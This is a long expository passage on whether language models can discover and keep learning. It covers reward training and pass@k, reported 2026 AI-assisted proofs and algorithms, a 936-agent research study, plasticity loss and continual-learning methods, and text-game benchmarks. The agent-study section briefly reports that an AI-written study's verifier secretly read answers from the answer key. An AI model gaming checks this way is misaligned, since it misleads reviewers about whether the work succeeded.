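Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few subjects. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate R1's reasoning and trained it for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in maths, programming, science, logic and following instructions. As with AlphaStar, a penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, but the researchers occasionally replaced the copy with the current model so that the model could keep changing.

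Success on single attempts rose by 14.7 percentage points in maths, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. On some puzzles, the original model failed however many times it tried, while the trained one succeeded almost every time. But on several maths tests where the original model already did well, pass@128 stayed level or fell, as Yue and colleagues had found.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model might gain a new ability when it is rewarded for combining skills it already has. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B invented functions that change a string of letters. They then hid the definitions and rewarded the model for applying two functions in a row. It learned to apply three in a row about 30% of the time and four about 15%, although it had almost never done either before. Rewarding it for single functions didn't have this effect,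 and neither did training it to imitate correct answers to the same two-function problems.

The difficulty of the training problems also matters. For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue pretrained small models on artificial word problems so they would know exactly what the pretraining data contained. Reward training on problems like those in pretraining improved pass@1 but hardly changed pass@128. Reward training on slightly longer problems improved pass@128, including on even longer problems.

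These findings are mostly compatible. Reward training mainly makes a model more reliable when it already solves most kinds of problem in a test. It can also teach a model to combine parts it has but rarely puts together, provided that the model sometimes succeeds or gets partial credit. This is consistent with a 2026 experiment by Clay and colleagues, in which partial credit taught a model a quotation it had almost never produced.

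The dispute is also partly about what counts as a new skill. A model that succeeds at a task once in 100 attempts arguably has the skill already. But a model that would succeed once in 10³⁰ attempts has it only in theory, and most people would call the skill new if reward training made it reliable.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. He found it with the company's model Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on one line, where a zero is an input at which the function equals zero. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this gives the best possible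 bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement already in Mathlib, and several proof checkers accepted it. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

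Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but showed that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. The previous best lower bound was 41.6%. Anthropic wrote in August that it didn't expect those techniques to lead to a full proof.

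Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge thought of combining two quite different ideas from a simplified problem, and picked the setting in number theory where they might work together. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced" him. The proof is modeled on an argument by Stepanov that settles a related problem about function fields. That argument relies on multiplicity, which is hard to find among the whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested that the chain should have $\sqrt{X}$ links for a sum over the numbers up to $X$, or 1,000 links for the numbers up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

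Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI couldn't have found the proof on its own, because Alpöge guided the work for months. Alpöge's account supports him on the guidance, but the proof still contains ideas from Claude that no person had published. Other results have needed much less guidance. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

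The proof also depends heavily on human mathematics. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a first look, the proof seems to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a set of conjectures and theorems linking distant parts of mathematics. An agent that had not learned from human text would first have had to rediscover decades of number theory.

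People don't yet understand the proof well. Alpöge said that a version in ordinary prose came to about 60,000 pages, and that an earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the Lean code to 76,000 lines (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*).

Even at that length, pass@k is of little use. If each line has ten tokens and a model picks an acceptable token 99.99% of the time, it would write the whole proof without a mistake about once in 10³³ attempts. A model can produce long proofs by building them in pieces, checking each piece and repairing the ones that fail.

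### Algorithms and a counterexample

Human direction played a smaller part in three other discoveries from late 2026. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps, and computer scientists had assumed that no method could reduce the exponent. They had assumed the same about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of $n$ points in a network, which takes about $n^3$ steps with the textbook method. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Williams and Josh Alman (2026) refute both assumptions with methods that take about $n^{1.9992}$ and $n^{2.9995}$ steps. For a million numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM saves only about 1% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. The result matters because researchers had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard.

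An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof. Williams and Alman then made it easier to read, removed its reliance on random choices and strengthened the result. The method modifies an old algorithm for multiplying matrices so that it performs only the operations needed for certain entries. Williams and her student Shyan Akmal had tried the same approach several years earlier with other starting formulas, but it hadn't worked. Williams thinks Claude could find the proof only because of the field's earlier work. She says a publicly available Claude model would have needed only two prompts to find it, given Akmal's notes and two older papers. The model therefore went beyond what people knew, but perhaps not very far.

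Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes a third standard assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on $n$ true-or-false variables can all hold at once, when each condition involves at most three variables. The hypothesis was that the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially with $n$. An internal Claude model discovered a subexponential algorithm that also counts the solutions, and there is a Lean proof that it works.

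In December, another internal model settled the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must map some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace containing only zero. Claude built an operator that doesn't. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) credits the discovery to the model. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. The auditors rebuilt the Lean proof, ran it through three independent checkers, and made sure the formal statement matched the original problem.

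Mathematicians found operators like this in the 1980s, but only in the more general setting of Banach spaces. Two preprints from 2023 claimed to prove that none exist in Hilbert spaces. If those preprints were in Claude's training data, imitating them would have made the wrong answer more likely. Claude still found the right answer, and a proof checker could confirm it without relying on anyone's opinion.

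These results refute the claim that a system starting from human text can never discover anything beyond human knowledge. They don't refute Silver and Sutton's narrower claim about imitation "in isolation", because models like Claude also learn from reward. Anthropic describes the models behind these discoveries only as internal or research versions of Claude, so outsiders can't tell how much of the ability came from text, from reward or from the tools the models used. No one knows whether an agent that started from scratch would have done better, since no such agent has produced a comparable result.

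### If everyone believed the Earth was flat

Silver imagines a language model trained in a society where everyone believes the Earth is flat. He argues that the model would believe it too, and that reasoning for longer wouldn't help unless it could test its beliefs against the world.

The model might do better than that if its training text included the right observations. Suppose the text records that the midday sun is directly overhead in one city and 7.2 degrees from overhead in another 800 kilometres north. If the sun is very far away, these figures imply a round Earth with a circumference of 40,000 kilometres. But they also fit a flat Earth with a sun about 6,300 kilometres up. At a third city, 8,000 kilometres north of the first, the angle would be 72 degrees on the round Earth and 52 degrees on the flat one. The model can work out which shape is right if the text includes this third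 angle. If nobody has measured it, the model can work out which measurement is needed, but someone still has to take it.

So the thought experiment is a good argument that discovery sometimes requires new observations, but a much weaker argument against pretraining. A text-trained model with a thermometer, a telescope or a laboratory can also collect observations, and it already knows how people have used them. The false belief would do harm only if it were strong enough to keep the model from making the measurement or accepting the result.

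Sutton draws a related distinction between mathematics and the physical world, telling Patel that "the empirical world has to be learned". Computation from known rules won't reveal how a new drug affects the liver if nobody knows the relevant ones.

That distinction still holds after the results of 2026, because all four discoveries are about mathematics or algorithms. A proof checker also gives a model much faster and more reliable feedback than most laboratories can. The discoveries therefore don't show whether text-trained models can work out an unfamiliar part of the physical world.

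### What 936 AI scientists found

An experiment with teams of research agents suggests that models may be better at checking ideas than at coming up with them. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues in which 936 agents worked for twelve weeks in 35 laboratories. People provided the hardware, budgets and research topics, but weren't supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and most of the agents' experiments were on smaller open-weight language models.

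The agents were good at checking work when they could run code. One agent editor read the code of three submitted studies and found a serious flaw in each within 15 minutes. In one study, the program meant to verify answers was looking them up in the answer key. Another editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned a study's main conclusion.

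Agents that could only read the text did worse than those that could observe results, which favours experience. The text-only agents caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The agents also struggled to interpret results. Among 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect.

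To measure originality, the researchers compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning with 166 papers on the same subject that major conferences had accepted:

| | Agents' studies | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

The comparison with conference papers puts the agents at a disadvantage, because conferences reject most submissions and favour new methods. Compared with 202 ordinary human preprints, the agents' studies scored only 0.39 points lower for novelty on a ten-point scale, and about two points higher for rigour. But two Gemini models gave those scores from the text alone, and all 21 text-only judges that the researchers tested elsewhere in the study failed a simple check with scrambled words. The conference comparison is probably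 more reliable, even if it exaggerates the gap.

In controlled trials, showing the agents one another's scores also made them explore less and crowd around an early leader. The pass@k results suggest that reward training can similarly narrow a single model's attempts. The Riemann proof shows that a model can have original ideas when an expert points it at a promising problem. Most of these agents were still studying small problems in test settings they had built.

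## Can a deep network keep learning for a lifetime?

A language model that finds a new algorithm normally has the same weights afterwards, so the discovery doesn't make it better at the next problem. Patel made this point central when he tried to give the strongest version of Sutton's case. In that version, language models can't learn on the job, however large they get, so they will need a new architecture, and once that exists nobody will need a separate training phase.

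In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) use the term "temporal uniformity" for an agent that runs the same algorithms at every moment of its life, learning a little and planning a little on every time step. Experience-first researchers need this to work in deep networks, but standard deep networks eventually fail when trained this way.

### The big world hypothesis

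Javed and Sutton (2024) base the case for lifelong learning on the big world hypothesis, which is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Such an agent can't observe the full state of the world or represent the right action for every state, so it has to rely on approximations.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital's interviewers that this is obvious because the world contains many other agents. Javed added that if the two largest AI systems are equally complex, neither can hold a complete model of the other. Faster computers don't remove the problem, because the other agents will have them too.

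An agent this small may need to keep learning even if the world never changes. Suppose a robot can store only one number for how slippery floors are, and it alternates between an hour on carpet, where the true value is 0.2, and an hour on tiles, where it is 0.8. The best fixed number is 0.5, which is always off by 0.3. If the robot keeps adjusting its number instead, it is nearly right within minutes of each switch.

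But a robot that can store two numbers and see which floor it is on doesn't need to adjust anything. The argument from other agents proves that every agent's knowledge is incomplete, but a memory or a long context might remedy that as well as changing the weights would. How much an agent gains from constant learning depends on how much it can store and how often it meets something new.

In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that deep networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Both could be true, because a model that all networks share can still leave out most of the details that matter in a particular place, such as one kitchen.

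### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

A network that keeps training can fail in two ways. It can lose old abilities when it learns something new, which is called catastrophic forgetting, or it can become worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. A fix for one may not help with the other.

Even a tiny network that multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results can forget. In task A, the inputs are (1, 1) and the right answer is 1, which the network gets with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. In task B, the inputs are (1, 0) and the right answer is −1. Training on B alone moves the first weight to −1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the answer on A drops from 1 to −0.5. Weights of −1 and 2 would have solved both tasks, but the training on B didn't penalize errors on A.

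Loss of plasticity can start with a single unit. A common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unit has one input, always between 0 and 1, and training has pushed its weight to −2 and its constant to −0.1. The output is then 0 for every possible input, and a slightly different weight would still give 0. Gradient descent therefore leaves the weight unchanged, and the unit keeps outputting 0 even if the next task could use it.

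### Thousands of picture tasks

Researchers had known about forgetting since the late 1980s, but the best demonstration of plasticity loss came in 2024, in the Nature paper *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, turned the ImageNet picture collection into a long series of small tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. With 1,000 kinds of object, there are about half a million possible pairs.

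Each task used a different pair. The network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and was then tested on 200 new ones. Later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones, so a falling score meant the network was getting worse at learning.

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The size of the updates affected when the decline began, but every setting did poorly by the end. One of the researchers independently reproduced the result to rule out a programming error.

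The researchers gave the network some help by resetting its output layer at the start of every task. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) omits this reset from its version of the test to keep the comparison fair.

In another experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. Up to about 40 kinds, it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images, but by 100 it was 5% less accurate. Forgetting wasn't the cause, because the network kept practising the old kinds. This is some of the clearest evidence that a prior, in this case earlier learning, can do harm. But the harm came from prolonged training with standard methods, which can happen whether or not the data comes from people.

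The reinforcement-learning tests used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", and PPO, an algorithm that developers also use to train language models on human feedback. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, PPO did well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Even with constant friction, it collapsed after improving for about 3 million steps, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. According to Dohare and colleagues, the agent forgot how to walk and then couldn't learn it again. Researchers usually stop such experiments at 3 million steps, which helps explain why few had noticed the collapse.

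### Why networks stop learning

A new network starts with small random weights, and it gradually loses the advantages of that start as it trains. Dohare and colleagues tracked three changes in a network as it learned 800 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels shuffled differently.

By the end, up to a quarter of the units were dead at one setting, meaning they output 0 for every test image. With Adam, the training algorithm most people use, around 60% were dead.

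The weights also kept growing. Large weights tend to make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, so a step size that works in one direction is too large or too small in another.

Finally, the units became more alike. The researchers measured this with the effective rank of a layer,

$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the layer's activity along its $k$-th independent direction. If ten directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 10. If one direction has 91% and the other nine have 1% each, it is only about 1.6, so the ten directions do little more work than two would.

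These changes accompany loss of plasticity but don't fully explain it. Dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, made loss of plasticity worse without noticeably worsening any of the three measures. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* proposes a different cause, the curvature of the loss function. Most of the directions in which that function curves usefully disappear before the network fails on a new task.

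### Replacing idle units

The simplest remedy is L2 regularization, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. It kept the network learning for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks, but helped only partly on the shuffled digits. On the ant task, the pull had to be so strong that the ant got stuck with a mediocre way of walking. Shrink and Perturb combines this pull with a little random noise added to the weights, which revives some dead units.

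Dohare and colleagues' own method, continual backpropagation, adds the randomness only where the network has least to lose. After each ordinary training update, it does the following:

1. It updates a score for every hidden unit, called its utility. If $h$ is the unit's output and $w_k$ are its outgoing weights, then

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$$

2. It sets aside units that are too young. A new unit is safe for a fixed number of updates, which was 100 in the ImageNet tasks and 10,000 for the ant.
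3. It adds a tiny fraction of the remaining units, the replacement rate, to a running count. When the count passes one, it picks the unit with the lowest utility.
4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero.

A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.3 contributes 2 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.6. A unit with the same outgoing weights and an output of 0.1 contributes only 0.08, so it is a much better candidate for replacement. The new unit's outgoing weights are set to zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does, but this also gives it a utility of zero, so it needs protection from replacement. Replacement is slow, happening about once every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units with a rate of one in 100,000.

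Continual backpropagation avoided plasticity loss in the ImageNet tasks and eliminated the deficit in the 100-object experiment. In the ant experiment, the researchers combined it with weak L2 regularization, because without it the results were very sensitive to the settings.

A network that started afresh for every ImageNet task would have ended up nearly as accurate as one trained with continual backpropagation. But continual backpropagation was faster. On the 5,000th task, it reached its best accuracy in 10 passes through the images, compared with about 125 for a fresh network.

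Other methods have had less consistent results. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025), every comparison method except a purely linear network lost plasticity on at least one benchmark. L2 regularization, which had worked well on ImageNet, was one of them. The linear network stayed plastic but was too simple to perform well.

### A step size for every weight

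Continual backpropagation decides which units to replace. Sutton's other proposal decides how fast each remaining weight should change. His algorithm for this, IDBD (incremental delta-bar-delta), dates from 1992. For a linear learner with inputs $x_i$, weights $w_i$ and error $\delta$ (the right answer minus the prediction), each step is

$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + \theta\,\delta\,x_i\,h_i, \qquad \alpha_i = e^{\beta_i}, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\,\delta\,x_i$$

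$$h_i \leftarrow h_i\,[1-\alpha_i x_i^2]^+ + \alpha_i\,\delta\,x_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the weight's own step size, $\beta_i$ is its logarithm, and $\theta$ controls how fast the step sizes change. The plus sign means the bracket counts as 0 if it is negative. The quantity $h_i$ is a fading record of the weight's recent changes.

If the latest example pushes the weight in the same direction as its recent changes, those changes were too small, and the step size grows. If it pushes the weight the other way, the step size shrinks. For example, with $\theta$ = 0.1, $\delta$ = 0.5, $x$ = 1 and $h$ = 0.2, $\beta$ rises by 0.01, and a step size of 0.1 becomes 0.101. With $h$ = −0.2, the step size would fall to 0.099.

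Degris and colleagues tested this on a problem with 20 inputs. Fifteen of the correct weights were always 0, and the other five were +1 or −1, with one of them switching sign every 20 examples. IDBD learned small step sizes for the fixed weights and large ones for the five that switched. It did as well as a learner designed with knowledge of which weights would switch. Adam and RMSProp gave all 20 weights nearly the same step size, because they set step sizes based on the size of the gradients, which were equally large for every weight in this problem.

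In a second problem, the learner had to track a drifting number from noisy observations. RMSProp took smaller steps when the number drifted faster, although it should have taken larger ones.

A practical weakness of IDBD is that the best value of $\theta$ depends on the size of the weights being learned. It shifted by five orders of magnitude when the researchers changed the five switching weights from ±0.1 to ±10. An agent that meets quantities of very different sizes during its life can't rely on an engineer to reset $\theta$ each time. Researchers have extended IDBD to networks with several layers, but Degris and colleagues still list its use in deep networks as an open problem. *Learning to Forget* (2026) adds an adaptive version of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, so that a learner can also discard what it no longer needs.

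### Learning without stored data

Most deep reinforcement learning systems store their experience to avoid the difficulties of learning from a live stream. DQN, the Atari-playing program, keeps up to a million past steps in a buffer and trains on random batches of them, which averages out unusual examples.

In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) tested DQN and two other standard algorithms without the buffer, making them learn from each step once, as it arrived, across 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks. Even with the best of 30 settings for each task, the algorithms typically did little better than random play. Older algorithms designed for streams also failed when used to train deep networks.

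Their remedy, Stream-X, rescales the inputs and rewards, keeps the activity in each layer within a steady range, and starts with few connections so that one example disturbs less of the network. It also limits every update. If the learning rule asks for a change $u$ to a weight, Stream-X updates a running maximum $m$ of the size of these requests and then moves the weight by $\Delta w$:

$$m \leftarrow \max(|u|,\,\beta m), \qquad \Delta w = \frac{\alpha u}{m+\varepsilon}$$

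Here $\beta$ is a number below 1 that makes the maximum fade, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. Suppose that after many proposed changes of about 1, a surprising event produces one of 1,000. An ordinary update would move the weight a thousand times as far as usual, while Stream-X would move it by less than $\alpha$.

With one configuration per algorithm, Stream-X often matched the versions with buffers. One Stream-X version learned the video game Pong on a chip with 512 kilobytes of memory, and its win rate rose from about 45% to 97%.

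Elsayed and colleagues also ran the ant for ten periods of 2 million steps each, on a floor that alternated between grippy and slippery. By the end of each period, the streaming agent walked at least as well as it had the last time it was on that floor. The performance of SAC, an algorithm with a million-step buffer, collapsed after the first switch and never recovered. The experiment doesn't show whether the streaming agent remembered how to walk on the slippery floor or relearned it each time.

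A real four-legged robot then learned to face a given direction over 11 hours in a busy laboratory, while people moved things around and the daylight changed. A fixed vision network, already trained by other researchers, processed its camera images, so the robot learned only how to act on the network's output.

### Language models

Dohare and colleagues didn't test language models, because a systematic study would require many training runs, each costing millions of dollars. They expect plasticity loss to matter little when developers fine-tune a model on a few new tasks, because the loss builds up over many tasks.

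Smaller studies suggest that long pretraining can make later fine-tuning less effective. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Jacob Springer and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to any change, which is closer to forgetting than to an inability to learn. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that models pretrained with stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, gain more from later fine-tuning. This fits the results on small networks.

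The evidence on forgetting is better, and part of it favours learning from experience. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal taught a 3-billion-parameter language model new skills in maths, science questions and tool use. Some copies imitated correct answers, and others learned from reward on their own answers. When both groups had learned the new skill equally well, the reward-trained copies had kept more of their old abilities. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Howard Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

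Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers to the new task move from what it would have said before. Suppose a question has two good answers, and the model already gives one of them 20% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time. Reward training mostly reinforces the common one, because the model has to produce an answer before it can be rewarded for it. Worked examples may happen to use the rare one, and learning to imitate them changes the model's answers much more.

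So learning from its own output helps a model remember, but it does this by keeping the model close to its pretrained behaviour. Reward isn't essential for reducing forgetting. In a small test with handwritten digits, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose target answers as close as possible to the network's existing ones.

Other researchers limit which weights can change. Jessy Lin and colleagues, in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), used a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a large table of memory slots. To teach it new facts, they updated only the slots that the model used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. The model's score on an older set of questions fell by 11%. It fell by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to the network, and by 89% when all the weights could change.

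Google's *Nested Learning* (Behrouz and colleagues, 2025) updates some parts of a network often and others rarely, which is a coarse version of Sutton's separate step sizes. Its models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, did somewhat better than comparable ones on language tests. These results are encouraging for the design, but the tests didn't measure learning over a lifetime.

Some companies already update their models' weights using data from users. Cursor, a programming tool, has a feature called Tab that suggests the next edit. The company reported in September 2025 that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and that it took one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. It later began updating Composer, its programming agent, in the same way about every five hours. Sutton told Sequoia Capital's interviewers that a language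 model's weights "never change" while people use it. When Huang brought up Cursor, Javed accepted Tab and Composer as examples of continual learning.

Javed objects that Cursor pools data from thousands or millions of users and makes one shared update. He wants to teach his own copy something specific without competing with 100,000 other people over what it learns. He also says that updating the whole model on one person's latest example would damage what the model had already learned. A large batch hides this problem because unusual examples average out.

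### Is forgetting "totally curable"?

Sutton told the same interviewers that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the right algorithm. He proposes combining learned step sizes with generate-and-test methods such as continual backpropagation.

The two-weight network shows why he wants both. A step size of zero on the first weight would protect task A, but then the network couldn't learn task B at all. Suppose the network generates a third unit that happens to be active only in task B. If that unit gets a weight of −1.5, the answer to B is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, which is right, and the answer to A is still 1. The cure works here if the network finds such a unit and learns not to change the first weight.

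Neither half does this yet in a large network. Dohare and colleagues write that continual backpropagation in its current form "does not tackle the forgetting problem". Its utility score measures only how useful a unit is on current data. If a network spends a month on pictures of vehicles, a unit that recognises zebra stripes will look useless, and the algorithm may replace it. The researchers suggest that a longer-term score might solve this.

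*A Simple Baseline for Stable and Plastic Neural Networks* (2025) measures both problems on the ImageNet tasks, but it tests memory only over the previous ten tasks. It also keeps each task's output layer and restores the matching one for testing, which an agent learning from a single stream couldn't rely on.

An older way to prevent forgetting is to keep the old data and mix it with the new. Developers can do this with text, though it takes extra resources. An agent that stores nothing can't do this, so the experience-first programme needs a method that works without stored data.

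The big world hypothesis also limits what a cure could achieve. An agent far smaller than its world can't keep everything it learns, so "totally curable" can only mean that the agent forgets what it is unlikely to need again. That is harder than remembering a fixed list of tasks, because the agent has to guess what it will need.

The published fixes have also worked only on a small scale. The largest network in which Dohare and colleagues prevented plasticity loss has 18 layers and roughly 11 million weights, while Oak Lab's planned trillion-parameter agent would be about 90,000 times larger. Their longest series, 5,000 ImageNet tasks, used a network with fewer than half a million weights, and their longest reinforcement-learning runs lasted up to 100 million steps. Stream-X played single Atari games for 200 million frames, about 39 days of play, with similarly simple networks. The language-model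 methods work at 1 to 8 billion parameters, but the results show only that they reduce forgetting after a few rounds of new training, not that a model could keep learning for years.

Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from the start, and that may well be the best way. Lin's memory slots also had to be in the model from pretraining onwards. But the reward-training results came from ordinary pretrained models, so developers can at least reduce forgetting without training a new one.

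Researchers can also work out after training which weights need protection. In 2017, DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation estimated how much each weight mattered to a task the network had already learned, and made the important ones harder to change. A developer could use such estimates to set the initial step sizes for an existing language model, then let IDBD or a successor adjust them. Comparing that model with one trained from the start on the same text would test Javed's claim directly.

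## Can a model with fixed weights learn from experience?

Until continual weight updates work in large models, a deployed language model has to store what it learns outside its weights. Developers let it reread its past attempts, write notes, save procedures or revise its own instructions. Sutton objects that none of this changes the weights. But in 2025 he and Silver defined a reinforcement-learning algorithm in a way that lets the algorithm adapt by any means, including in context.

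### Three attempts at poisoning a king

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on 20 new text games with hidden rules. In Poisoner, the player attends three banquets, serves the king one of eight dishes at each, and learns only whether he accepts it. His tastes stay the same when the menus change. In the version the agents played, he wanted dishes that were spicy, meaty, fragrant, soft and not sweet. He didn't care whether they were sour, salty or hot.

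If each of the eight features can be required, forbidden or irrelevant, the king could have 3⁸ = 6,561 different sets of tastes. An agent running on the model Kimi K3 narrowed them down over three attempts:

1. In the first attempt, it got a dish accepted. That leaves 2⁸ = 256 possibilities, because each feature either has to be as it was in that dish or doesn't matter.
2. In the second, it compared the accepted dishes from both attempts and concluded that sourness doesn't matter, which leaves at most 128.
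3. In the third, the king accepted a dish that wasn't hot. The agent ruled out temperature too, leaving at most 64 possibilities, and went on to test saltiness.

In three of its five attempts, an agent running on the weaker GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets, although the king had sometimes rejected dishes listed first.

Kimi K3's weights were the same after the third attempt as before the first, so everything the agent had learned about the king was in text it could reread. It could store such knowledge in several forms:

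| Form | What it might contain | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full record in the prompt | Every menu, dish and reply | The oldest attempts, once the record is too long for the context window |
| Written notes | "Sourness doesn't matter" | The dishes that supported the conclusion |
| Stored skill | A program that picks dishes with the right features | Lessons from failures, if it saves only what worked |
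| Revised instructions | "Compare features and ignore menu position" | The evidence for each instruction |

Losing the evidence can hurt an agent's later performance. In GemForge, a game about combining gems, one agent tried to fuse jade with opal and failed. It later rewrote its instructions to forbid a whole class of fusions, including ones it had never tried, and its score stayed at 83 out of a possible 791 for its last three attempts.

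In these games, the program running the game decides whether an attempt succeeded. Elsewhere the agent may have to judge its own work, which makes a wrong note harder to catch. *Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes replaying a decision with and without the note that came from it. The recommender keeps the note only if the right item comes up sooner with it, so this works only when somebody knows what the right item was.

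### How much do agents improve?

Li and colleagues had each agent play 15 of the games five times and five harder ones ten times, in three separate trials. They scaled the scores so that 100 is the best known or estimated result. The gain in this table is the average of the last two or three attempts minus the average of the first two or three:

| What the agent kept between attempts | Kimi K3: average score | Kimi K3: gain | Claude Opus 5: average score | Claude Opus 5: gain |
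|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Full record | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Short lessons (Reflexion) | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| Reasoning strategies (ReasoningBank) | 40.1 | +8.3 | 45.3 | +12.3 |
| Revised instructions (EvoTest) | 48.0 | +1.8 | 51.3 | +9.4 |
| Procedures from successful attempts (Agent Workflow Memory) | 37.0 | +4.8 | 37.8 | +0.7 |

This is good evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn from experience in Silver and Sutton's sense. The weights are the same in every row, and the agents improved only if they kept something. The agents also couldn't have learned the games' rules in pretraining, because the researchers invented the rules and made some absurd. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't.

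Li and colleagues think a full record can work better than a summary because the agent can recheck the evidence and revise its conclusions. That fits the results for Kimi K3, but Opus 5 did about as well with short lessons as with a full record. With Kimi K3, a full record also took 1.26 million input tokens per attempt, compared with 0.38 million for short lessons.

The researchers also tested models in OpenCode, a program that lets a model use files and run code, and recruited 21 to 30 college students for each game:

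| Player | Best score | Average score | Rise per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.22 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 6.30 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | 2.72 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 1.83 |

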